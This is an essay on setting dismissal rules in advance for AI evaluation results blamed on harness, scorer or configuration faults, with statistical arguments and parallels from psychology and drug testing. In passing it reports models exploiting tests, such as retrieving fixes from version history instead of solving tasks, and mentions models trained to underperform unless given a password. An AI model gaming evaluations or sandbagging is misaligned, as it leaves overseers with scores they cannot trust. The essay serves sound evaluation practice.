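# Pre-specified criteria for dismissing AI evaluation results as harness or measurement faults

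## How an AI evaluation produces a result and where the test itself can fail

In an AI evaluation, the evaluator gives an AI system a task and applies a rule to its output. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests to find out how capable a model is, whether it could help someone do serious harm, and whether it stays within the limits its developer set. Companies use the results to help decide whether to release a model. When a result looks odd or disappointing, the evaluators may conclude that the test was at fault rather than the model, and sometimes they are right.

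A fault is a defect in the test. It can be in the harness, which is the software around the model (its prompts, tools, control loop, memory and retries); in the instrument, which is the task or the scorer; or in the configuration, which covers settings, resources and network access. A dismissal is any decision to discount a result because of a fault. The evaluator may void the run, which removes it from the reported count, repeat it, rescore it, or keep the number but attribute it to the fault.

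The problem is that evaluators usually know the result before they look for a fault. Preregistration means filing a time-stamped record of a study's plan and rules before its results exist. For an evaluation, that record can include a dismissal rule, which lists the faults that justify dismissing a result, the evidence required for each fault, and what the evaluators then do with the run.

### One run, from task to reported score

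A run is one attempt by one model at one task, from the start of the task to the final score. In older benchmarks, a run could be a single question and answer. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, for example to fix a bug in a software project, and something can break at any step.

The run begins with the task, which consists of instructions, a starting state such as a copy of the project's code, and a condition for success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a typical defect, found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If the instructions ask for a script without naming a file path, and the tests look for it at one particular path, an agent can do the work and still fail. Tasks can also break after release. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that adapts existing benchmarks to shared infrastructure, found several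 benchmarks whose published solutions failed the benchmarks' own tests, usually because the software environment had changed since release.

Defects of this sort are instrument faults and can be common. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench Airline, in which an agent changes bookings for a simulated customer. Removing those tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0% on a strict measure (solving a task five times out of five). Some of that rise was to be expected because the search started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, though the models that judged each case were not shown whether the run had passed.

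The harness passes the instructions to the model and turns the model's replies into actions. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, compared the replies with the actions and found mismatches. When Gemini issued a command to scroll down five clicks, its harness scrolled up by 600 ticks. The harness for Qwen3.5 silently dropped every tool call after the first. These are clear harness faults, because the model's reply was correct. The same comparison can also show that the model was at fault, as when a model described a triple-click but emitted a double-click.

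Those actions take effect in a sandbox, an isolated machine that keeps the agent away from real systems. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a cluster that treated each task's recommended memory as a hard ceiling. A momentary spike in memory use could make the system kill the container, sometimes in a run that would otherwise have succeeded. This configuration fault was large enough to change scores. A sandbox can also lack data that a task needs. One task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, requires the computer's battery percentage, but the folder that should hold the figure is empty on the released machine.

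Configuration errors can also inflate scores. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, in an apparently misconfigured environment that held the project's full version history, including later fixes, which the model read. Open network access has a similar effect. When Cursor, which makes its own coding agent, sealed the version history and restricted internet access on the related SWE-bench Pro, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of legitimate internet use, such as reading documentation, but Cursor's audit of the transcripts found that 63% of the successful Opus runs had retrieved the fix instead of working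 it out.

At every step the harness also has to call the model, usually over a network and often through another company's servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, sent the same questions to the same open models through different providers and got different scores. Some providers hit rate limits and returned errors, while others returned empty or truncated replies. One never received the reasoning effort setting, so three levels of effort produced the same performance. In this comparison, Epoch AI marked a question wrong if it still returned an error after three tries, but it normally clears such errors before publishing results.

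When the agent stops, a scorer judges the outcome and records a result. The scorer may be code, a second model with a rubric, or a person, and it can reject good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the scorer had rejected acceptable work. For example, one benchmark failed an agent that had correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked for. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. The audit sampled only failures, so it does not estimate how many passes were wrong.

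The harness also keeps a transcript, the step-by-step record of what the model wrote and did. Anyone who wants to show that a fault occurred will rely on the transcript, so a fault in it is especially troublesome. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports such a fault in the archives of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents. To check an airline booking, the scorer replayed the correct actions in the environment the agent had used, and the environment added them to the same list as the agent's actions. In 68% of 2,334 records, the scorer's actions appeared as the agent's. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. Liu's first audit missed 73 affected records because it looked for the copied actions only at the end of each record.

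The last step combines the runs into the single figure that most readers see, which depends on how broken runs are treated. *Scoring Policy*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, gives an example with four runs: one correct, one incorrect, one in which the scoring code crashed, and one in which a grading model returned an unreadable verdict. The software averages only the runs with a verdict and reports an accuracy of 0.5. If the third run had instead crashed while the agent was still working, an optional setting would have scored its unfinished state, and a fail would have lowered the accuracy to one third.

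Liu's best case shows the same thing at full scale. On that leaderboard, a general-purpose harness trailed a harness written for the airline benchmark by 13 points, over nine models and the 41 tasks that touch the database. The benchmark computes a score only when a conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and quit without formally ending the conversation. The scorer therefore graded only 51% of its runs, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures, with no error message. When Liu graded those runs under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose harness's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the two harnesses tied.

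### Faults, model errors and chance

The three kinds of fault overlap in borderline cases. Liu's runs went ungraded because the harness ended conversations one way and the scorer used a different rule for when a conversation had ended, though each was reasonable on its own. This could be classed as a harness fault or an instrument fault. For dismissing a result, the label matters less than being able to identify the mechanism in the records.

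The distinction between a fault and a model error matters more, and it is rarely clear from the score alone. Epoch AI saw replies that providers cut off below the agreed length and, rarely, replies in which the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Both can leave a question unanswered, but only the provider's error is a fault. UK AISI bases the distinction on which model's output failed. It marks an answer incorrect if the tested model ignores the required format, but leaves the run unscored if a grading model returns an unreadable verdict.

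A harness may also work exactly as designed and still keep the model from performing at its best. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Whether a weak harness counts as a fault depends on what the test was supposed to establish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats avoidable underperformance as a measurement failure when the claim is about what a model can do at its best. When the claim is a comparison between models, it accepts a shared harness that may not bring out the best performance from any of them. An evaluator who didn't state the claim in advance can therefore call the same harness adequate or defective after seeing the score.

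Scores also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each of twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times. With nothing changed between passes, a combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature (the degree of randomness in the model's choice of words) to zero did not remove the spread, because the software and hardware that serve a model also introduce small differences. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then moved towards different solutions. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, three attempts at one task from an identical starting state scored between 0.000 and 0.679.

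A surprising result is weak evidence of a fault, because chance can also produce one. A fault has a cause that someone can find and repair, but an unlucky run doesn't, so the remedy is to run the evaluation more times and report the runs together. Some faults come and go in a way that resembles luck. For example, Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but it has not formally measured the effect.

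The software that launches runs can at least partly distinguish faults from bad luck. In the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering problems, this software classifies every failure and repeats only the runs that failed because of infrastructure, such as a dropped connection or a used-up quota. Repeating poor answers as well would give the model extra tries and inflate its score. Retrying only faults still carries some risk. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* points out that if a bug mainly affects certain inputs, those inputs get more attempts than others, and it advises evaluators to check afterwards whether the retried runs scored differently.

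### Which result is unwelcome

An unwelcome result is one that the party running or commissioning the test would rather not report. Which result is unwelcome depends on the test. On a capability benchmark, it is a low score, because the developer hopes for a high one. In a dangerous-capability test, such as one of whether a model can break into a computer network, it is a high score, which may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. In a safety test, the evaluator gives the model an opportunity to do something prohibited and records whether it does, so the unwelcome result is the prohibited act.

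A convenient dismissal can therefore push a score either way. Voiding failed runs raises a capability score, discounting successful break-ins lowers a dangerous-capability score, and voiding runs with a prohibited act makes the model look better behaved. The same fault may be behind each dismissal. If a container runs out of memory halfway through a coding benchmark, the model's score drops, and somebody will probably investigate. The same crash in the break-in test makes the model look less dangerous, so the developer has much less reason to investigate.

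A convenient correction can still be right. OpenAI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting the test instead of doing the work, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Kirgis and colleagues cite a correction in the other direction, made because a scoring bug in METR's own task suite had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%.

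In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a model a safety test of 100 runs, and the model fails 20 of them by doing the prohibited thing. The limit for release is a 10% failure rate. Reviewers then check the records and void 16 runs because of faults they find.

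## Why dismissing a result after seeing it biases an evaluation

The effect of those 16 voided runs depends on how many of them were failures. Suppose the reviewers voided 12 of the 20 failing runs and 4 of the 80 passing ones. Eight failures would remain among 84 runs, a failure rate of 9.5%, which is under the 10% limit. If the reviewers had instead voided 5% of each group (1 failing run and 4 passing ones), 19 failures would remain among 95 runs and the rate would still be 20%.

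The evaluators in this example may have been honest, and each of the 16 runs may contain a real defect that a reviewer can point to in the transcript. The argument that the 9.5% is biased depends on three premises: long runs often contain some defect, evaluators search unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, and deciding whether a defect matters takes judgement. If all three hold, honest dismissals will tend to move a score in the direction the evaluators wanted.

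### The arithmetic of selective voiding

Let p be the model's true failure rate, and assume for now that the faults did not change the outcome of any run. Let vF be the share of failing runs that the reviewers void, and vP the share of passing runs. The failures that stay in the count make up p(1 − vF) of all the runs, and the passes that stay make up (1 − p)(1 − vP). The reported failure rate is therefore

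p(1 − vF) / [p(1 − vF) + (1 − p)(1 − vP)]

In the example, p is 0.20, vF is 0.60 and vP is 0.05, which gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.76), or 9.5%. If vF equals vP, the two factors cancel and the formula gives p regardless of how many runs the reviewers void. Even voiding half of the runs would then reduce only precision. The formula also covers other kinds of test if "failing" stands for the unwelcome outcome, such as a successful break-in.

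The same relation is simpler in odds, because voiding multiplies the odds of failure by (1 − vF)/(1 − vP). The true odds here are 1 to 4, and the multiplier is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so voiding cuts the odds by more than half. When the rate is close to a limit, a single voiding decision can determine whether the model meets it. If the reviewers had voided 11 failing runs instead of 12, the reported rate would have been 9 in 85, or 10.6%, which is above the limit.

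### How honest reviewers arrive at unequal rates

A blemish is any irregularity in the record of a run, whether or not it affected the result. Longer runs have more steps where one can occur. The 60,000 coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected contain 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per run. If each call had a 1% chance of a small irregularity, such as a timeout or a cut-off reply, about 27% of those runs would contain at least one. For runs of 200 calls, the figure would be 87%. The 1% is illustrative, because audits usually count only defects serious enough to change a verdict. Still, even a low rate of minor irregularities per step can give a reviewer something to object to in most long runs. This applies much less to benchmarks of single questions and answers, where a run has few steps that can go wrong.

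Asymmetric scrutiny means searching unwelcome results for faults more closely than welcome ones. Reviewers often have a sensible reason for it, since their time is limited and an unexpected failure is a good place to look for a bug. Dong and colleagues re-examined only failures, and Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed.

Self-interest can have the same effect. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) cite a large body of research showing that people interpret ambiguous information in their own favour and find convincing justifications for doing so. They argue that researchers do the same without any intent to deceive. In AI, the person interpreting an ambiguous record often has a stake in the result. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) write that a root cause of inflated results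 is that the people who design a system also certify how well it performs.

This evidence is about people in general and about incentives, so a direct count of how many passing and failing transcripts AI evaluators read would be stronger. Reviewers do sometimes check passing results, as when METR searched GPT-5.4's successes and lowered its estimate. But METR is an outsider and has less reason than a developer to prefer one answer. Asymmetric scrutiny is best treated as a tendency that grows with the reviewer's stake in the result.

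Unequal searching alone can produce the 9.5% failure rate, even if the reviewers apply the same standard to every transcript they read. Suppose that 60% of the failing runs and 60% of the passing runs contain a blemish that the reviewers would accept as a reason to void the run. They read all 20 failing transcripts and void 12, but they read only 7 of the 80 passing transcripts and void 4. That leaves 8 failures among 84 runs, or 9.5%. If they had read every transcript, they would have voided 48 passing runs instead of 4, leaving 8 failures among 40 runs, or 20%.

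Judgement adds a second source of inequality. For example, an agent's network request might time out at step 12. The agent retries successfully, carries on, and at step 60 deletes a file it was told to leave alone. One reviewer may think the timeout made the agent's situation unrealistic, and another that it had nothing to do with the deletion. Both positions are defensible, and a reviewer who hopes for a good result will find the first easier to accept.

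Psychologists face a similar choice with outliers, which are values far from the rest of the data. Simmons and colleagues reviewed roughly 30 articles in one journal to see how researchers decided which reaction times to exclude. The cutoff for "too fast" was 100 milliseconds for some researchers and 300 for others. The cutoff for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and some researchers used percentages or standard deviations instead. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them afterwards. *Big little lies*, a compendium of ways to reach a significant result by flexible analysis, cites a review that listed 39 techniques for identifying outliers. Vankov (2023) found that even the same researchers used different methods in studies of the same phenomenon, so settled disagreements between laboratories can't explain all of the variety.

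Some faults are unambiguous, such as a container crashing before the model receives the task. Bias can enter when it is unclear whether something was a fault, and long transcripts tend to contain more of these ambiguous cases.

### Rerunning only the bad results

Evaluators can produce the same bias without removing any runs. Suppose the developer decides that something looked wrong in each of the 20 failing runs, repeats each one once, and reports the second result instead of the first. If the runs are independent and the model fails 20% of the time, the expected reported failure rate falls to 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, even though neither the model nor the test has changed.

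Independence is a strong assumption when a test contains many different tasks. In data from Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview, run in a harness called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the model would solve 88% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. It solved 52.9%. Some tasks were nearly hopeless for this model and others fairly easy, so it was more likely to fail a second attempt at a task if it had failed the first.

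The rerun formula needs a correction when failure rates differ between tasks. If task i has failure rate pᵢ and repeated attempts at it are independent, the expected rate after rerunning every failure once is the average of pᵢ². This equals p² plus the variance of the failure rates between tasks, where p is the average failure rate. In a safety test that repeats one scenario 100 times, the variance is zero and the result is the 4% above. If the model always fails the same 20 of 100 tasks and never the others, the rate stays at 20%. Most tests fall between these two cases. If half of the tasks each have a 40% failure rate and the other half have none, the expected rate after reruns is 8%, which still passes the limit.

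Rerunning only the failures can raise a score substantially, even when attempts are far from independent. An evaluator who reran DeepSWE-preview's failures up to four times each and counted any success would report 52.9% instead of 34.4%.

Repeating the whole test after a bad result is less crude, but it also makes a pass more likely. A model with a true failure rate of 12% should fail a test that requires a rate below 10%. On 100 independent runs, it has about a 23% chance of passing by luck. If the developer may discard one bad result and repeat the test, the chance rises to about 40%.

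A rerun can also seem to confirm that there was a fault. Chance alone can move a benchmark score by several points between identical passes. An unusually low score is probably partly due to bad luck, so the next score will probably be higher even if nothing was repaired. If an evaluator sees a low score, adjusts a timeout, reruns the benchmark and gains two points, the gain is very weak evidence that the timeout was the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point difference at the typical level of noise takes about nine passes for each version, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

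Psychologists have long had a milder form of the same habit, deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at the results. In a survey cited by Simmons and colleagues, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to doing this, and many believed it did little harm. Simmons and colleagues simulated researchers who started with 10 observations in each group and tested for an effect each time they added one more to both. When no effect existed, these researchers still found one 22% of the time, compared with the 5% that the conventional standard allows.

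### How far flexible choices can move a result

Selective stopping is only one of the choices available to a researcher. Simmons and colleagues tested the effect of several, alone and combined, by generating random data for two groups of 20 with no real difference between them, 15,000 times for each kind of flexibility. When the simulated researcher could add 10 observations to each group after a disappointing first test, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 7.7%. When the researcher could run three experimental conditions and drop one, it rose to 12.6%. When the researcher had both options and could also choose between outcome measures and decide whether to control for gender, it reached 60.7%.

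"False-Positive Psychology" also describes an experiment that produced a false finding with real people. The researchers played one of three songs to each of 34 students, and reported that those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard an instrumental piece. Every statement in the report was true, but it left out the third song, the other measures they had collected and the fact that they had checked the results after about every 10 participants. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father.

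Simmons and colleagues suggest that their figures may be too low because they did not simulate the exclusion of participants or trials, the choice that most resembles voiding a run. André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, studied exclusion with simulated experiments and a re-analysis of existing data. He compared two common practices, looking for outliers across the whole dataset and looking within each experimental condition separately. Looking within conditions produced false-positive rates as high as 43%. It measures each value against the average of its own group, so a researcher may keep a value in one group and exclude the same value in the other. Any chance difference between the groups then affects which values the researcher keeps.

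André treats this as one example of how any exclusion procedure that isn't blind to the hypothesis may inflate the error rate. Reviewers who know which runs failed aren't blind either, and their case is arguably worse because they can see the outcome that the evaluation counts.

Blind exclusion can still bias a result if the criterion is bad. Karch (2023), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, repeated André's simulations with groups that really differed, and removed extreme values without regard to group. In one ordinary case, with normally distributed data and a sample of 250, this understated the difference by 18%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only 56% of the time. Voiding every run that took unusually long would be a comparable mistake in an AI evaluation. The rule could be applied without seeing the scores, but if the model fails most often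 on long tasks, the rule would still remove mostly failures. Karch objects to removing a value merely because it is extreme, but he says researchers should remove or correct data that equipment failure has made wrong.

AI evaluators have more choices in how they run and analyse an experiment than most psychologists, and can try the alternatives at far lower cost. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists dozens of these choices, including setting retry rules, handling refusals and removing runs for reasons chosen later, and proposes a registration template to constrain them. To show how these choices can affect results, Vaccaro tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the plausible answer,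 three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of the experiment.

On Vaccaro's index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Her versions ranged from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1.0. A researcher who chose a version after seeing the answers could therefore report strong anchoring, none or the reverse, and defend the chosen design each time. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether models anchor. The outlier rule was one of six factors, and models may differ from one another, so the full range is weak evidence about the effect of exclusion alone.

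Evaluators also have discretion over the harness. Leech and colleagues list "harness hacking", choosing the evaluation code after comparing scores, among 44 questionable practices. Llama-65b scored about 30% lower on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, under one widely used harness than under two others, because each formatted the prompt slightly differently. A developer could have called the first harness faulty to dismiss its own low score, or called the other two faulty to dismiss a rival's high score. Leech and colleagues show that such practices are possible and give examples, but they don't estimate how common they are.

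None of these figures transfers directly to a safety test. The 60.7% and the 43% are false-positive rates in comparisons between groups, while a safety test usually estimates a single rate. The psychological studies are evidence for the mechanism, but the formula above is a better guide to the size of the bias in a particular evaluation, because it needs only the failure rate and the two void rates.

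### When unequal void rates are correct

The formula assumed that faults don't affect outcomes, but on a capability benchmark they do. A crash, a missing file or a scorer that rejects good work turns successes into failures far more often than the reverse. An honest reviewer will therefore void more failures than passes, and a rule requiring equal rates would leave the error in the results. I find no good reply to this objection, as far as it goes. Liu's correction of the airline leaderboard removed a 13-point gap between two harnesses, and it was right even though it helped one side almost exclusively.

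An example shows the limits of the objection. A model attempts 100 coding tasks, and on a sound test it would solve 80% of them. In 20 runs, spread at random, the sandbox hits a memory limit. Fifteen of these runs fail, and in the other five the agent recovers and passes. Of the remaining 80 runs, 64 pass and 16 fail. The raw score of 69% is too low. Voiding all 20 affected runs removes 48% of the failures and only 7% of the passes, but it gives the correct score of 80% (64 out of 80).

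The reviewers may be tempted to go further in two ways. They could void the 15 affected runs that failed and keep the five that passed, which gives 81%. Or they could void all 20 and also four of the 16 genuine failures because of some harmless flaw, which gives 84%. The memory fault justifies neither step. A statistical test can show that the void rates differ by more than chance, but not how much of the difference came from the fault and how much from the reviewers.

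The objection has different implications for other kinds of test. In a dangerous-capability test, the same memory limit causes break-ins to fail when they would otherwise have succeeded. Correct voiding would then remove mostly low results, which the developer would like to keep, and would make the model look more dangerous. In a safety test, a crash usually ends the run before the model has done anything prohibited, so it tends to produce a false pass. The developer in the opening example voided 60% of the failing runs and 5% of the passing ones. To defend those rates, it would have to identify a fault that makes a model commit the prohibited act. An instruction that mistakenly authorised the act would be such a fault, but a crash or a slow network normally wouldn't.

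Dismissing results can bias those that remain, even when the fault is real and the reviewer is impartial. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* gives an example from stroke research. If a treatment kills the animals with the most brain damage, the survivors in that group will have less damage on average, and the treatment may look beneficial. Similarly, the runs in which an agent gets furthest into a network may use the most memory and be the most likely to crash. Voiding the crashed runs would then remove the strongest attempts. The coding example avoided this problem only because the memory fault occurred at random.

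Psychologists have had a similar argument over André's advice. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a commentary on his article, notes that his simulations left out situations in which excluding outliers across conditions makes selection bias worse, and it recommends excluding them within conditions in those situations. The right procedure depends on how the bad data arose, which may not be clear from the data alone.

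Evaluators therefore need evidence of the fault that doesn't come from the score. *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data* accepts that excluding outliers is sometimes better than reporting a misleading result, but advises researchers to exclude them, where feasible, only with independent corroboration, such as the experimenter's own observations. A system log that records each killed container would provide this evidence for the memory fault. The log covers both passing and failing runs, so reviewers can check all 100 in the same way.

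## What makes a fault a valid ground for dismissal

A log of killed containers is good evidence of a memory fault, but it doesn't settle whether a particular result should go. The container may have died after the model had already given a wrong answer, or because the model itself filled the memory. A fault is a valid ground for dismissing a result if it meets four conditions:

- Evidence other than the odd result shows that the fault exists.
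- The fault occurred in the run in question.
- The tested model did not cause it.
- It could have changed the result.

Evaluators also have to look for the same fault in the results they welcome, or asymmetric scrutiny will bias the score.

### Evidence from outside the result

Anthropic began studying container memory because its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The mismatch alone could have meant that the leaderboard was wrong or that one side had been lucky. The useful evidence was a count of infrastructure errors, which caused up to 6% of tasks to fail, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability to solve them.

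Evaluators can't tell from a score that the test is broken unless they already know what the score should have been, and they usually run the test because they don't know. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, called this problem the experimenters' regress. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, summarises it as a circle in which a correct outcome is one that comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome.

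Collins's example was the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* recounts the case. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland measured vibrations in a large aluminium bar, and in 1969 he claimed about seven detections a day, far more than cosmological theory allowed. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them. People could dismiss Weber's detector as faulty or the others as insensitive, depending on whether they believed in his waves. The physicists Collins interviewed admitted to judging the experiments partly by things like personality, nationality and a university's prestige.

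A developer that expected 60% on a new benchmark and got 40% can blame the harness, and a rival can defend it, but neither knows what score a sound harness would have produced.

The usual solution is calibration, testing the instrument on a case with a known answer. Some of Weber's critics sent electrostatic pulses into their bars and eventually persuaded him to do the same. The comparison suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Collins replied that calibration works only if the substitute signal affects the detector in nearly the same way as the real one. In Weber's case, one researcher objected that a pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar.

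Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, answers that the gravitational-wave dispute was atypical, and that in most experiments the substitute signal is clearly adequate. Where it is doubtful, physicists put considerable effort into checking it. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, says Franklin sees calibration as a way to validate results independently of their interpretation, which an evaluator with an unwelcome score needs to do.

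For most AI evaluations Franklin seems to be right, because cases with known results are easy to produce. An evaluator can submit the task author's own solution, which should pass, and an empty one, which should fail. Evaluators can also rerun an older model whose usual score they know. In guidelines from March 2024, METR suggested a more demanding check with a "password-locked" model, one trained to act less capable unless it sees a password. If the evaluation brings out a model's full abilities, the lock shouldn't affect the score.

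Collins's objection still has some force. The author's solution uses the approach the author had in mind, so it may pass a scorer that rejects every other correct approach. A model that researchers trained to misbehave may do so more obviously than one that picked up the tendency by accident, so a safety test that catches the trained model could miss subtler cases.

Dismissing a suspiciously high score also requires outside evidence. METR advised evaluators who suspected that a model had memorised a task to look for specific signs, such as long verbatim quotation of an existing solution, before excluding the task. A high score compared with other tasks was not enough evidence.

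### Linking the fault to the run

If a harness drops its network connection in 3% of runs, the evaluators have to show that it did so in the run they want to dismiss. Otherwise, an intermittent bug could excuse any result they didn't like. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) allows a laboratory that tests medicines to invalidate a result only if someone observed and documented an event during the test that can reasonably explain the result.

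Sometimes one piece of evidence can justify dismissing many runs. Chemists may inject a reference solution at intervals to check that an instrument still reads correctly. If the readings show a malfunction, FDA advises the laboratory not to use any data from the suspect period, whether passing or failing. Similarly, once evaluators had established that an AI provider had an outage or that a scorer was broken, they would only need to show that a run fell within the outage or used that scorer.

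A fault is a valid ground for dismissal only if the model didn't cause it, because a test is supposed to count the model's mistakes. Suppose an agent deletes a file and the scorer crashes because the file is missing. The crash is real and the log records it, but voiding the run would remove the agent's error from the count.

"Cause" needs a narrow meaning here, since a model contributes to almost everything that happens in its run. Even a timeout on an overloaded server might not have occurred if the model had finished sooner. A workable rule is that the model caused the problem if the same behaviour would have ended the run in the same way had the evaluation worked as specified. This rule is hard to apply if the evaluator never wrote down specifications such as the memory limit or the time allowed.

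### Whether the fault could have mattered

In the previous section's example, an agent's network request timed out at step 12, and the agent deleted a protected file at step 60. To dismiss that result, reviewers should be able to explain how the timeout could have led to the deletion. They could do so if the lost reply had contained the instruction to leave the file alone. If the agent had already read that instruction and the retry restored everything else, it's hard to see what the timeout changed. The question is harder when a fault changes the model's whole situation, as when someone accidentally leaves a safety test connected to the internet.

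The condition uses "could have" because nobody can replay a run without the fault and get the same random choices. Evaluators can't assume that the model would otherwise have passed, but if they had to prove it, they could hardly dismiss anything, even a run whose container died before the model received the task.

An experiment Anthropic published in February 2026 shows how wrong that assumption can be. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The strictest setting, 1x, killed any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. The infrastructure error rate fell with each looser setting, from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources (3x) and 0.5% without a cap.

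Between 1x and 3x, the error rate dropped by 3.7 percentage points, but the change in scores was within the range of chance (p = 0.40). Anthropic's explanation is that most of the tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was never on course for a correct solution before it hit the limit and lost its container.

Anthropic says it observed this in its data but gives no count of such tasks. A non-significant difference also doesn't rule out a real effect. Scores across the moderate settings varied by just under two points, which could hide a small gain. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat crashed runs as typical.

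Voiding crashed runs can make a score less accurate even if every dismissal meets the four conditions. In a hypothetical evaluation, 58 of 1,000 runs crash, and the model passes 580 of the other 942. The score is 58.0% if the crashes count as failures and 61.6% if they are voided. If the model would have passed only 8 of those 58 runs on a working harness, the correct score is 58.8%. Voiding the crashes would then overstate the model's ability by nearly three points, while counting them as failures would understate it by less than one, because the crashes fell mostly on tasks the model would have failed. Repairing the harness and rerunning the 58 tasks removes the need to guess how the model would have done on them.

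Above 3x, the extra resources changed what was being tested. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points between 3x and no cap, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run that avoided an infrastructure error this way had passed, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests. The uncapped setting scored 6 points above 1x (p < 0.01). On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, raising memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts at each.

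A developer whose containers ran under the strict limit therefore couldn't claim the full 6 points as compensation, since much of the gain came from an easier test. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The two should be close enough that scores at either level differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, an upper limit of three times the guaranteed amount met this standard. Once both numbers are written down, a container's death is evidence of a fault only if it happened below the upper limit, because the test's own rules call for killing a container that exceeds it.

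### Checking the results that nobody wants to dismiss

A log makes it easy to check every run for a memory fault. Defects that only a human reader can find take more work to find, but reviewers can read a random sample of the passing runs to estimate how often the same defect occurs in them.

In a dangerous-capability test, wrongly concluding that a model is safe may do far more harm than delaying a release by a month. This is a good reason to require stronger proof before discounting a successful break-in than before discounting a failed one, provided that the evaluators set both standards in advance. They should still read the runs that suggest the model is safe.

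### How drug laboratories handle a failed test

The FDA's guidance on out-of-specification drug test results contains the closest existing rule for deciding when a test, rather than the thing tested, was at fault. A result is out of specification when it falls outside the limits set for the drug, such as a tablet measured at 89% of its stated active ingredient when the permitted range is 90% to 110%. The guidance isn't binding, but it interprets binding regulations that require manufacturers to investigate every such result, even if they have already rejected the batch.

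The laboratory first investigates its own work. The analyst keeps the test solutions and informs a supervisor, who goes over the method with the analyst, examines the raw data, verifies the calculations and checks the instruments and reference materials. They then test specific explanations. For example, they can inject the same solution again if they suspect that an instrument briefly malfunctioned.

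FDA also advises analysts who notice an obvious error during a test, such as a spilled sample, to record it immediately and stop. They shouldn't finish an analysis they expect to invalidate just to see the result. AI evaluators could follow the same rule by having the harness stop a run when it detects a fault, before anyone has seen a score.

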